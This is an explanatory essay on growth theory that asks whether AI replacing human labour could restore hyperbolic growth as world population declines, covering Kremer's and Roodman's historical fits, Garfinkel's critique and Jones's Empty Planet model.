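# Whether AI that replaces labour can restore hyperbolic growth as population declines

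## How ideas, people and machines drive growth

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reports that output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Growth theory attributes most of this kind of long-run growth to new ideas, such as better seeds or a better way to run a warehouse. People come up with these ideas, so a shrinking world population should, other things equal, find fewer of them. Women in rich countries already have too few children to keep the population constant. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make up for the missing people by doing the work of researchers and other workers. In some models, it also makes growth accelerate without limit, as growth seems to have accelerated through much of human history.

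### Three kinds of growth

Let A be the level of technology and g its growth rate, the percentage by which A rises in a year. Suppose that the growth rate depends on the level already reached:

g = g0 × (A/A0)^ε

A0 and g0 are the starting level and growth rate of A. The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how much the growth rate changes as A rises. If ε is zero, the growth rate stays at g0 and growth is exponential. At 2% a year, for example, A doubles every 35 years. If ε is negative, growth slows as technology advances.

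A positive ε is the interesting case. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so each doubling takes less time than the one before it, always in the same proportion. Intervals that shrink in a fixed proportion add up to a finite total, which means that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The solution of the equation shows when the time runs out:

A = A0 × (1 − ε g0 t)^(−1/ε), which reaches infinity at t = 1/(ε g0)

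This is hyperbolic growth, and the date is its finite-time singularity. With g0 = 2% and ε = 1, the date is 1/0.02 = 50 years ahead. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and all the doublings together take 50. A smaller positive ε only postpones the date, to 500 years ahead at ε = 0.1. Real progress comes in lumps, but this changes the conclusion little. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements that arrive at random moments instead of continuously, and finds that a positive ε is still the only requirement for a singularity, though there is now a spread of possible dates instead of a single one.

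Between the exponential and the hyperbola lies a third kind. Let the growth rate rise with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A:

g = g0 × [1 + ε ln(A/A0)]

This equation is almost the same as the first while A is close to A0. As A rises, the two diverge, because here the growth rate itself grows exponentially, at a rate of ε g0 a year, and A never reaches infinity. This is double-exponential growth. In the table, all three kinds of growth start at 2%, with ε = 1 for the two that accelerate. The entries show technology as a multiple of its starting level, with the growth rate at that moment in brackets.

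| Years from the start | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 1.9 (3.3%) | 2 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.2 (2%) | 3.4 (4.5%) | 5 (10%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.3 (5.3%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.6 (5.4%) | infinite |

For the first quarter of a century an observer with imperfect data would have trouble telling the columns apart, and a rising growth rate alone does not settle which of the last two is the right one. "Explosive growth" is a loose name for both, meaning growth that keeps accelerating. (Some authors attach a number to it instead: Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the phrase for growth of world output above 30% a year.)

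Double-exponential growth requires a logarithm where economists usually write a power, but Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it is more than a curiosity. Feedback happens in rounds, because a better machine must be finished before it can help build the next one. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however large the gain per round. With this delay, feedback that would produce hyperbolic growth if it acted instantly can produce double-exponential growth instead.

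The singularity date is the latest moment at which land, energy or another limit the equation leaves out can begin to bind. It should not be read as a forecast of infinite output, and the people who build these models do not read it that way. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes output will become infinite. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory, say that basic physics rules out infinite output and, just as firmly, everlasting exponential growth. They do take seriously a path that resembles the hyperbola for some time, until such a limit binds. A hyperbola may still describe growth well up to then. In the table, it covers a fiftyfold rise in technology before its last year.

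### Where ideas come from

So far A has risen by assumption. To explain it, economists need two equations, one for output and one for ideas. The first is the production function, which links output Y to the inputs that go into it. A common version has technology A, capital K (machines, buildings, tools) and people N:

Y = A K^α N^(1−α)

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The exponent α is the capital share, which in a competitive economy equals the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek put this fraction at roughly a third in the developed world. N is the population, which can also stand for the workforce as long as a constant fraction of people work.

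The exponents on K and N add up to one because a firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory with the same machines and the same number of workers. It does not have to invent the product again. Doubling both capital and people therefore doubles output with technology unchanged, and doubling technology as well quadruples output.

Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. Jones compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once somebody has written the code. Paul Romer won a Nobel prize in 2018 for work that built a theory of growth on this property. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the number of ideas per head, so an extra person makes everybody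 richer by inventing something but not by bringing a shovel.

The second equation is the ideas production function:

g_A = c N^λ A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of technology, c is a constant, and N is research input, which may be a fixed share of the population or all of it. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) uses the whole population because it assumes that everyone can produce goods and ideas at the same time.

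The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to parallel research. Doubling the number of researchers may less than double what they achieve, because different teams sometimes make the same discovery at the same time. At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 68%. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to ideas, or how much harder it becomes to improve technology by another 1% as technology advances. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. Many papers write the equation with φ (phi) instead of β, where φ = 1 − β.

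Almost everything turns on β. If it is zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth, and economists speak of fully endogenous growth. If it is positive, a constant number of researchers produces growth that gets slower and slower, although technology still rises without bound. This is semi-endogenous growth. To hold the growth rate steady, N^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which gives

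g_A = λn/β

where n is the yearly growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ = 1 and β = 2, a research force that grows by 1% a year sustains growth in technology of half a percent a year, and one that stops growing sustains none. If the population instead shrinks by a rate η (eta) each year, a rate of 1% halves it in about 70 years, and with β positive or zero Jones derives what he calls the Empty Planet result, in which living standards level off while the population vanishes.

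Even within the semi-endogenous model, Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to a growing population. The rest came from more schooling, a better match of people to jobs and a rising share of people in research. These gains run out, however. The research share cannot pass 100%, and schooling makes researchers better but does not make each generation better than the last by a steady percentage. N is also a number for the world, or at least for all the countries that produce ideas. Luxembourg, for example, relies mostly on inventions made elsewhere, and a country with a falling population can keep growing for a long time on foreign discoveries.

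### The loop from output to people to ideas

If N stays fixed, the ideas production function is the growth equation from the start of the section with ε equal to −β. A positive β then means growth that slows, and hyperbolic growth is out of the question. It comes back if N rises with A. Suppose that every doubling of technology also doubles the number of people who do research. N is then proportional to A, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λ−β), and

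ε = λ − β

Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β and exponential if the two are equal. The condition for hyperbolic growth is easier to meet if N responds to technology more than one for one.

Something like this seems to have happened for most of history. Output fed people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. Michael Kremer built a model of world population on this loop in 1993. Davidson describes the same history in terms of accumulable inputs, which an economy can increase by investing part of its output, as it does when it builds machines. On Davidson's account, labour was accumulable over the last 10,000 years, along with capital and technology, because richer societies raised more children who survived to working age.

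As countries grew rich, people chose smaller families, a change that demographers call the demographic transition, and extra output stopped leading to extra people. The rest of the loop is intact, as ideas still raise output and output still pays for machines. Human labour is the one input in the production function that more output does not increase.

AI could restore the feedback loop by replacing human workers with machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that if AI can do the work of people, labour can accumulate again, because an economy can build workers as it builds other equipment. The loop would then no longer depend on fertility. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, distinguish a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one field makes research in other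 fields more productive, from an economic one, in which higher output funds further research.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) models the simplest version of the technological loop by applying the ideas production function to AI software, assuming that AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers, so research input is proportional to A, and ε is again λ − β. The paper takes a value of 0.39 for ε from estimates of past progress, which means each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. This figure is for software alone and doesn't account for any shortage of computers or data, or for the physical work an economy also needs, such as growing food and mending roofs.

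### Machines in place of people

Economists measure how easily machines can replace workers by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. If the elasticity between two inputs is above one, they are gross substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. If it is below one, they are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Left and right shoes are the extreme case of complements, with an elasticity of zero. Cobb-Douglas production has an elasticity of exactly one, which is the boundary between substitutes and complements.

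The difference is very large once machines become plentiful. Take an economy in which machines and people carry equal weight in production, and multiply the machines by a thousand while the number of people and the technology stay the same. At an elasticity of one half, output almost doubles, and adding more machines can never raise it beyond double. With Cobb-Douglas, it rises 32-fold. At an elasticity of two, it rises 266-fold and then grows nearly in proportion to the machines, whatever happens to the number of people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in the rewritten *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, judge that the elasticity between capital and labour today is not above one. They see the central question about AI as whether and when it will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

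A single elasticity leaves out important detail, because machines take over work task by task. Let f be the automated share, the fraction of tasks in a sector that machines do instead of people. If the tasks are gross complements, even a high f may do little for growth. A computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, as Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He calls such tasks weak links and argues that growth will accelerate only when machines do the vast majority of them. Until f reaches one, part of the loop still depends on N, which may be falling by η a year.

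## What long-run data say about past hyperbolic growth

AI can restore hyperbolic growth only if the world once had it. The evidence on this comes from estimates of world population and output that go back thousands of years, and most of the older estimates are poor.

### The doomsday equation

The first people to fit a hyperbola to world population were three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at dates between the time of Christ and 1958, and found a curve that typically came within about 7% of them:

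N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

Here τ (tau) is the number of years left until the singularity. The best fit put the singularity at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exponent on τ is almost exactly one, so the growth rate of population on this curve is almost exactly proportional to population, and ε is about one. The engineers reasoned that animals compete for food as they multiply, whereas people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger human population may grow faster.

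On that date, 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

*Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, points out that population was still ahead of the formula's schedule in 1994, halfway between the article and the predicted date. But the growth rate had fallen below the curve by the 1980s. On the curve, population grows by 0.99/τ a year, which is 1.5% in 1960 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth was 2.0% a year in the 1960s and 1.8% in the 1980s. Population had built up enough of a lead to hide this change until the 1990s. A hyperbola can therefore keep matching the level of a quantity for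 years after the process behind it has changed.

### Why more people would mean faster growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the pattern an economic explanation. Suppose that people produce output from land T, with θ (theta) as land's share:

Y = A N^(1−θ) T^θ

The amount of land is fixed, so T can be set to one. Dividing by N gives income per person:

y = A / N^θ

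With technology unchanged, more people on the same land means less income for each of them. Kremer then adds the assumption of Thomas Malthus that population grows when income is above some level ȳ, close to subsistence, and shrinks when income is below it. If population adjusts quickly, income never gets far from ȳ, and population depends on technology alone:

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/θ), so g_N = g_A / θ

where g_N is the growth rate of population. Kremer considers one third a generous figure for θ. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology ends up feeding 3% more people, none of whom is any richer than before.

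The last step concerns where technology comes from. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use what anyone invents, then g_A = cN. This is the ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 0. Putting the two growth rates together gives

g_N = (c/θ) × N

The population growth rate is proportional to population, as on the engineers' curve. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population size, population would grow exponentially instead.

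Ideas may of course get harder to find. With λ and β back in the equation, the growth rate of population is proportional to N raised to the power

ε = λ − θβ

When the number of researchers doubles with each doubling of technology, growth is hyperbolic if λ > β. In Kremer's model the condition is only λ > β/3, because each 1% rise in technology raises population by about 3%. At λ = 1, population growth is therefore hyperbolic for any β below 3. If the model also includes capital, land's share may be nearer 0.1 than 1/3, which would raise that limit to 10.

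The Malthusian assumption has some independent support. Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land were associated with denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer compiled estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Across the whole series, each additional billion people is associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and the line relating growth to population passes close to the origin, as the model requires. When Kremer estimates ε instead of assuming it, he gets values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weights the periods and whether he stops in 1960 or 1980.

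A strong correlation between population and its growth rate over the whole period is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rose sharply in the last two centuries. Kremer checked whether the relationship held at earlier dates. In his simplest test, it disappears for a while after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and again in the first half of the 17th century, when the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty killed enormous numbers of people. If longer periods get more weight, which makes sense because shocks average out over them, the relationship holds at every date after 4000 BC.

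Growth since the Second World War is evidence against the idea that technology accelerated by itself and population merely followed. Kremer shows that if the number of people contributed nothing, the growth rate of technology would have to rise roughly with the cube of its level, so a doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology did about double in the decades after the war, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that.

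Kremer's other test compares regions. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from each other. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people, and the model predicts that their technology and population density would grow faster. By 1500, the Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. The regions ranked in the same order by technology. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools, while the last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

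These odds assume that nothing else varies with land area. A larger landmass probably has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and its people can copy from more neighbours, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having more inventors. The model also predicts the ranking of the landmasses better than their population densities. To match the density of the Old World, Kremer has to assume that people are about six times as inventive as in his regression on the long series, and even then the model predicts less than a fifth of the density in his data for the Americas. He blames this partly on poor estimates of the starting population and partly on the simplicity of the model.

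### A fit to world output

Population figures miss growth in income per person, so Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. He calculated it by multiplying population by income per person, taking the income figures mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison gives figures for the years 1 and 1000 and for increasingly frequent dates from 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BC and earlier, Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year, and he fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming income moved in step with population. He acknowledges that this second assumption makes income fall after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe.

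In Roodman's model, the growth rate of output Y is a constant times Y^ε, less depreciation, plus a random shock. Each shock affects everything that comes later. For example, a plague in the Bronze Age might delay the invention of the wheel and everything that people built on it. Kremer's regressions add each period's error at the end, whereas Roodman works out the full range of paths output could have taken from each observation to the next. He then chooses the parameter values that make the recorded history most probable.

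His preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is ε = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is about half of Kremer's value for population but still far above zero. Starting from output in 2019, the median path reaches infinity in 2047. If the model is right, the chance that a path never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. Other choices of sample move the median date to 2041 or 2060. Raising or lowering all the old figures together, in line with their uncertainty, moves it by only three or four years, though errors that differ from one date to the next could have a larger effect.

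The model fits the very distant past poorly. When fitted to data starting in one million BC, it implies a 98% chance that growth among early humans would never take off. Early humans may have been lucky, but Roodman also suspects that a single set of parameters cannot describe the periods both before and after people learned to speak.

The model also fits recent decades poorly. Since 1960, each observation has fallen lower in the model's range of likely outcomes than the one before. The hyperbola that best fits twelve thousand years of history has an ε of 0.55 and output becoming infinite 28 years after 2019. The formula for the singularity date then implies that output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. That is almost twice the average of 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, a period in which world output doubled.

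Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. He takes his model's projection of it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that instability could lead to explosive growth or to collapse. When he lets production use up natural resources in a version of the model with several inputs, output accelerates for a while and then collapses to zero.

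### Guesses and jumps

The most thorough criticism of this work is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to what appears to be one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman relies on the same population source for this period. Published estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they are largely copied and adjusted from each other.

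Garfinkel ran a regression on only the population data up to 1700 and got a range for ε of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. If the data are reliable, this rules out Kremer's value of one. It doesn't rule out zero, which would mean exponential growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. Roodman replied that any ε above zero leads to a singularity, so rejecting one particular value matters little. He is right about the mathematics, but the range includes zero, so growth may not have accelerated at all before 1700.

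Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended the hyperbolic view in the same discussion, used a simpler calculation. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. Nobody thinks population grew that much (Kremer's table shows about 40-fold growth), so growth must have sped up. But if population in the year 1 was higher than estimated and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is quite possible. Christiano conceded that an error of this size is plausible and that the data between the years 1 and 1500 therefore provide very little evidence.

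Garfinkel argues instead that the growth rate jumped. Foragers, farmers and industrial societies each had their own typical growth rate, and the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change from the farming rate to the industrial one. Robin Hanson had proposed a version of this in 2000, in which world output is the sum of several exponentials, each dominant in turn. Garfinkel thinks jumps fit historians' accounts better. Farmers can accumulate draught animals and cleared land, which wandering foragers cannot, and an industrial economy does not depend on plants and muscles for its energy. He also thinks that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of invention. For example, part of the rise in population after 1500 came from the transfer of potatoes and maize out of the Americas, which did not happen because there were more inventors.

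Christiano objected that a model with three exponentials has more parameters to adjust and still fits the centuries since 1500 badly, because growth rose gradually. Garfinkel answered that a transition that took a few hundred years and reached countries at different times would look gradual in world totals. Roodman accepts that growth may have come in episodes, since output in 1820 was already surprisingly high for a model fitted only to earlier data. Holden Karnofsky, who has used the feedback loop in his own arguments about AI, calls the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes.

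Both sides agree that growth rose enormously between 1500 and 1900. They disagree about whether this was the late part of a very long acceleration, and the data from before 1500 are too weak to settle the question. The answer matters less for the future than it might seem, because a history of separate jumps in growth could also suggest another jump. Hanson expected one, after which output would double in days or weeks. Garfinkel thinks someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should consider a third jump more likely than not, although he would not rely on that reasoning alone.

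### How the loop broke

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, at 2.0% a year in Kremer's table, and has fallen since. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, dates the end of the hyperbolic trend in population to about 1970.

Kremer's full model predicts such a break. For income to stay at ȳ, population has to grow 1/θ times as fast as technology. Births can keep up when technology improves by 0.01% a year. But technology improves faster as population rises, and people can raise only so many children. Once births can't keep up, income per person begins to rise. The demographic transition follows, partly because richer parents' time is more valuable and partly because they spend more on educating each child. The feedback loop between population and technology therefore ends without any shortage of food or land. Worldwide,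 births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

The break also helps explain why growth in living standards stopped accelerating. Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that, under a semi-endogenous model, it is unsurprising that growth in the leading economies has not risen since about 1880.

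Roodman finds this only partly convincing. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a steady rate. More schooling and more researchers may have made up for the missing population growth, but it would be odd if they had offset the decline so closely. In Roodman's theoretical model, output feeds back into every input, and steady growth essentially never happens. Economists get steady growth only by assuming that some input grows at a constant rate set outside the model.

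### From people to machines

If Kremer is right, a workforce that grows with output can keep growth accelerating for a very long time even though ideas get harder to find. This is the strongest support history offers for an AI-driven explosion, but it is weak evidence that machines would have the same effect, because the past acceleration depended heavily on how strongly population responded to technology. With λ = 1, β = 2 and θ = 1/3, ε is 1/3 in Kremer's model, and population grows hyperbolically. With the same λ and β, ε is −1 in a loop where research input only doubles when technology doubles, and growth slows down. A hyperbolic past is therefore compatible with a β at which growth from AI that improves its own software would slow down. Machines might respond to technology more strongly than people did, since factories can build machines faster than parents can raise children, but data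 on human births can't show how much more strongly.

Past hyperbolic growth was also mainly growth in the number of people. Income per person hardly changed for most of history, and by the time it rose quickly, the link from output to births was already weakening. To restore hyperbolic growth, AI would have to make living standards rise at an accelerating rate while world population shrank for generations, and the long-run data contain no period when this happened.

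Machines have accumulated quickly since 1800, but they did not keep growth accelerating once births stopped responding to output. This counts against the idea that more capital is enough by itself, but not against the idea that machines able to do everything a worker does would be enough, because the machines of the last two centuries needed people to run them. Erdil and Besiroglu see the historical acceleration as support for their case that AI could cause explosive growth, but they say the case would still persuade them if this account of history turned out to be wrong.

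## Growth models with a shrinking population

Growth stopped accelerating when births stopped responding to output, but population kept growing, and economists built their growth models for a constant or growing population. Jones asked what happens in these models when population shrinks. He considers permanent decline a real possibility because fertility elsewhere has been following that of rich countries downwards. The conventional view was that world population would settle at eight or ten billion.

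### A finite amount of research

To keep the model simple, Jones leaves out capital. Output is then Y = A N, and income per person is just A, the level of technology. Population falls at a constant rate:

N = N0 × e^(−ηt)

In the fully endogenous case, with β = 0 and λ = 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so it falls by η a year as well. If it starts at g0, it is g0 × e^(−ηt) after t years. Adding up this growth over time gives

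ln(A/A0) = (g0/η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

The last bracket rises from zero towards one, so income per person levels off at exp(g0/η) times its starting level. Jones starts with technology growing at 1% a year. If the population also shrinks by 1% a year, income per person levels off at 2.7 times its starting level, while the number of people approaches zero.

If β is positive, ideas also get harder to find along the way. Multiplying both sides of the ideas production function by A^β and adding up over time shows that A^β, rather than the logarithm of A, now rises in step with the total amount of research done so far. The solution is

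A/A0 = [1 + (β g0/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

and the ceiling is [1 + β g0/(λη)]^(1/β). Jones uses two pairs of values that fit the same evidence on research returns: β = 3 with λ = 1, and β = 2 with λ = 0.75. With both rates at 1% again, these put the ceiling at 1.59 and 1.91 times today's income, a gain of roughly 60 to 90%. An economy that kept growing at 1% a year would gain as much in 46 to 65 years.

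The table shows income per person as a multiple of today's. Technology starts out growing at 1% a year in every column, and the population shrinks by 1% a year in all but the last.

| Years from now | Population left | Fully endogenous | β = 2, λ = 0.75 | β = 3, λ = 1 | β = 3, constant population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.88 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
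| 200 | 14% | 2.37 | 1.75 | 1.53 | 1.91 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 2.70 | 1.90 | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| Ceiling | 0% | 2.72 | 1.91 | 1.59 | none |

Income covers half the distance to its ceiling in 49 to 73 years in the two semi-endogenous cases, and in 97 years in the fully endogenous one. The half-lives in Jones's article, 85 to 133 years and about 250 years, match a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year. A slower population decline raises the ceiling, but much less when β is positive. At 0.5% a year, the ceiling is 7.4 times today's income in the fully endogenous case and 1.9 to 2.5 times in the semi-endogenous ones.

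### Why a small population is different from a shrinking one

In Jones's model, growth ends when the population shrinks at a constant rate, because such a population will only ever do a finite amount of research. Even a tiny population would keep raising living standards without limit if it stayed constant. With λ = 1 and a decline of 1% a year, the shrinking population's total research equals what a constant population of today's size would do in 100 years, which is why the last column of the table reaches 1.59 after 100 years. A constant population one tenth the size would need 1,000 years to do as much.

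This depends on everyone having ideas during ordinary work. In Romer's 1990 model, people have to choose between research and production, and a very small population has too few customers to make research profitable. An economy with a constant population can therefore also stagnate if that population is small enough.

The table also shows that a shrinking population reduces income only slightly at first. With β = 3, income after 50 years is less than 5% lower than it would be with a constant population, even though the population has fallen by 39%. Most of the slowdown in those years comes from ideas getting harder to find, so a few decades of data from a country with a falling population could hardly confirm or refute the Empty Planet result.

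### When people choose how many children to have

Jones also builds a version in which the rate of population decline results from people's choices instead of being assumed. People divide their time between working and raising children, and care about both their consumption and how many descendants they have. They ignore the possibility that their children may have ideas that benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. Jones sets the parameters so that people spend an eighth of their time on children and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year. He then works out the ideal policy when the benefits of those ideas are included.

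If society adopts this policy soon enough, the economy heads for what Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos, in which population grows by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43% a year, forever. People would have to live very differently, spending 46% of their time raising children.

The Empty Planet is the other stable outcome, even under the ideal policy. An extra child is valuable to its parents and, through the ideas it may have, to everyone else. As knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, new ideas add a smaller and smaller percentage to the existing stock, so the child's value to everyone else falls towards zero. In the end only its value to its parents is left, and the ideal policy leads to the same shrinking population that parents choose on their own.

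An unstable point lies between these two outcomes, where population grows by 0.26% a year and technology by about 0.1%. The economy moves towards the Expanding Cosmos if technology is still growing faster than that rate when society adopts the ideal policy, and towards the Empty Planet if it is growing more slowly. In the second case, the population grows for a while under the policy but eventually shrinks, and from then on income per person rises by only another 31%.

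Under Jones's equations, an economy that starts with technology growing at 1% a year and loses 0.5% of its people each year takes about 240 years to reach the unstable point. By then, income per person has doubled and the population has fallen by 70%.

The point of no return is a less secure result than the Empty Planet itself, because it requires a good outcome that society can miss, and for some parameter values there isn't one. When Jones makes the satisfaction from extra consumption fall faster as people get richer, and keeps his other main assumptions, the Expanding Cosmos disappears and every path ends in stagnation. "Best" here means best for a family line that values having many members. Economists disagree about how to count the welfare of people who will exist under one policy but not under another.

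Jones does not offer the model as a forecast. He mentions three developments that could overturn it: AI that helps produce ideas, a fall in death rates to zero, and the spread of groups that have large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades.

### More machines and land for each person

When a population shrinks, fewer people share its machines and land. Several economists have built models in which this keeps income per person growing after technology has stopped improving.

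In *Semi-Endogenous R&D Growth Model with Negative Population Growth*, Sasaki and Hoshida let workers move between research and ordinary production. As the population falls, people leave research until, after a finite time, nobody does any and technology stops improving. Income per person still keeps growing, at a rate that approaches a positive constant. Jones points out that this happens because capital in their model never wears out. As the population shrinks, a fixed stock of machines provides more machines per person.

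In Robert Solow's growth model, whether capital per person can rise forever as the population shrinks depends on how fast machines wear out. People invest a fixed fraction of output, and a fraction δ (delta) of the capital stock wears out each year. If the population shrinks more slowly than δ, capital per person cannot rise forever. As it rises, each extra machine adds less output, investment no longer covers the wear, and the capital stock starts to shrink, eventually falling as fast as the population. If the population shrinks faster than δ, capital per person rises forever, even with no investment. Jones puts δ at 3 to 5% a year or more and population decline at 1% or less, so this second case does not arise in practice.

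The effect can even go the other way. Christiaans (2011), in *Semi-endogenous growth when population is decreasing*, assumes that firms learn from each other's investment, so that capital has a benefit beyond its ordinary contribution to output:

Y = K^(α+μ) N^(1−α)

where μ (mu) measures the extra benefit. Know-how here depends on the size of the present capital stock, and an economy that lets its machines wear out without replacing them loses some of what it knew. In a mild population decline, the capital stock ends up shrinking faster than the population, and income per person falls. It rises in the long run only if the population shrinks by more than δ(α+μ)/α a year. With α = 1/3, μ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, for example, a population decline of 1% a year makes income per person fall by 0.18% a year. For income to rise, the population would have to shrink by more than 6.5% a year, which would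 halve it in less than 11 years.

Land and minerals are a better candidate than machines because they wear out slowly or not at all. In Kremer's model, income per person is A/N^θ, where A is technology, N is population and θ is land's share of income. If technology has reached its ceiling and the population keeps shrinking at a rate of η a year, income per person grows at θη a year forever, so strictly speaking it doesn't stagnate. But with θ = 0.1, income per person doubles only after the population falls about a thousandfold, from today's 8.3 billion to about 8 million, which takes almost 700 years at a decline of 1% a year.

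Even this small gain relies on land and people being reasonably good substitutes. Jones asks whether Robinson Crusoe, alone on an Earth full of land and resources, would really have an extremely high income. He cites a later model by Sasaki in which capital and labour are gross complements, so long-run growth comes from technology alone, however much capital each person has.

Eden and Kuruc (2023) compare the resources gained per person when population falls with the ideas lost. A 1% smaller population leaves more natural resources for each person, which raises income by about θ%. It also produces fewer ideas, which in the long run lowers income by about λ/β%, or a third of a percent on Jones's values. They conclude that the loss of ideas dominates, because natural resources account for only a small share of world income. That share has shown no trend in recent decades while world population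 doubled, though it should have risen if resources were becoming a serious constraint. Kuruc (2026), in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, extends the argument to the environment more broadly, and adds that lower fertility works too slowly to do much about climate change.

### Better-educated people

The most common objection to the Empty Planet result is that research depends on people's knowledge and skills, or human capital, as well as on their number. If h is human capital per person and N is population, research input is h × N, which can keep growing as long as h rises faster than N falls.

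Jones replies that h would have to rise forever at a steady percentage rate, and that this is possible only in a very special case. Suppose that a year of schooling adds an amount of skill proportional to h^p, where h is the level already reached, and that some skill is lost over time. Steady exponential growth then requires p to be exactly one. If p is lower, h levels off, and if p is higher, h grows faster than exponentially, which nobody has observed. With p equal to one, each generation would have to gain a constant percentage more skill from its 16 years of school than the last, even though every child starts out knowing nothing. Jones knows of no evidence for this in data on individual people. If p is below one, more schooling raises the ceiling on income but doesn't remove it.

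*May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?* (Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira, 2022) makes the assumption that Jones rejects, that human capital per person can grow at a constant rate forever. In the simplest version of the model, every 1% fall in population raises human capital per person by an extra 1%. Total human capital, h × N, then grows at the same rate whatever happens to the population, and technology improves without limit. This treats skills as if survivors could inherit them like machines, but an engineer's training is lost when the engineer dies, and somebody has to teach the next one from the beginning.

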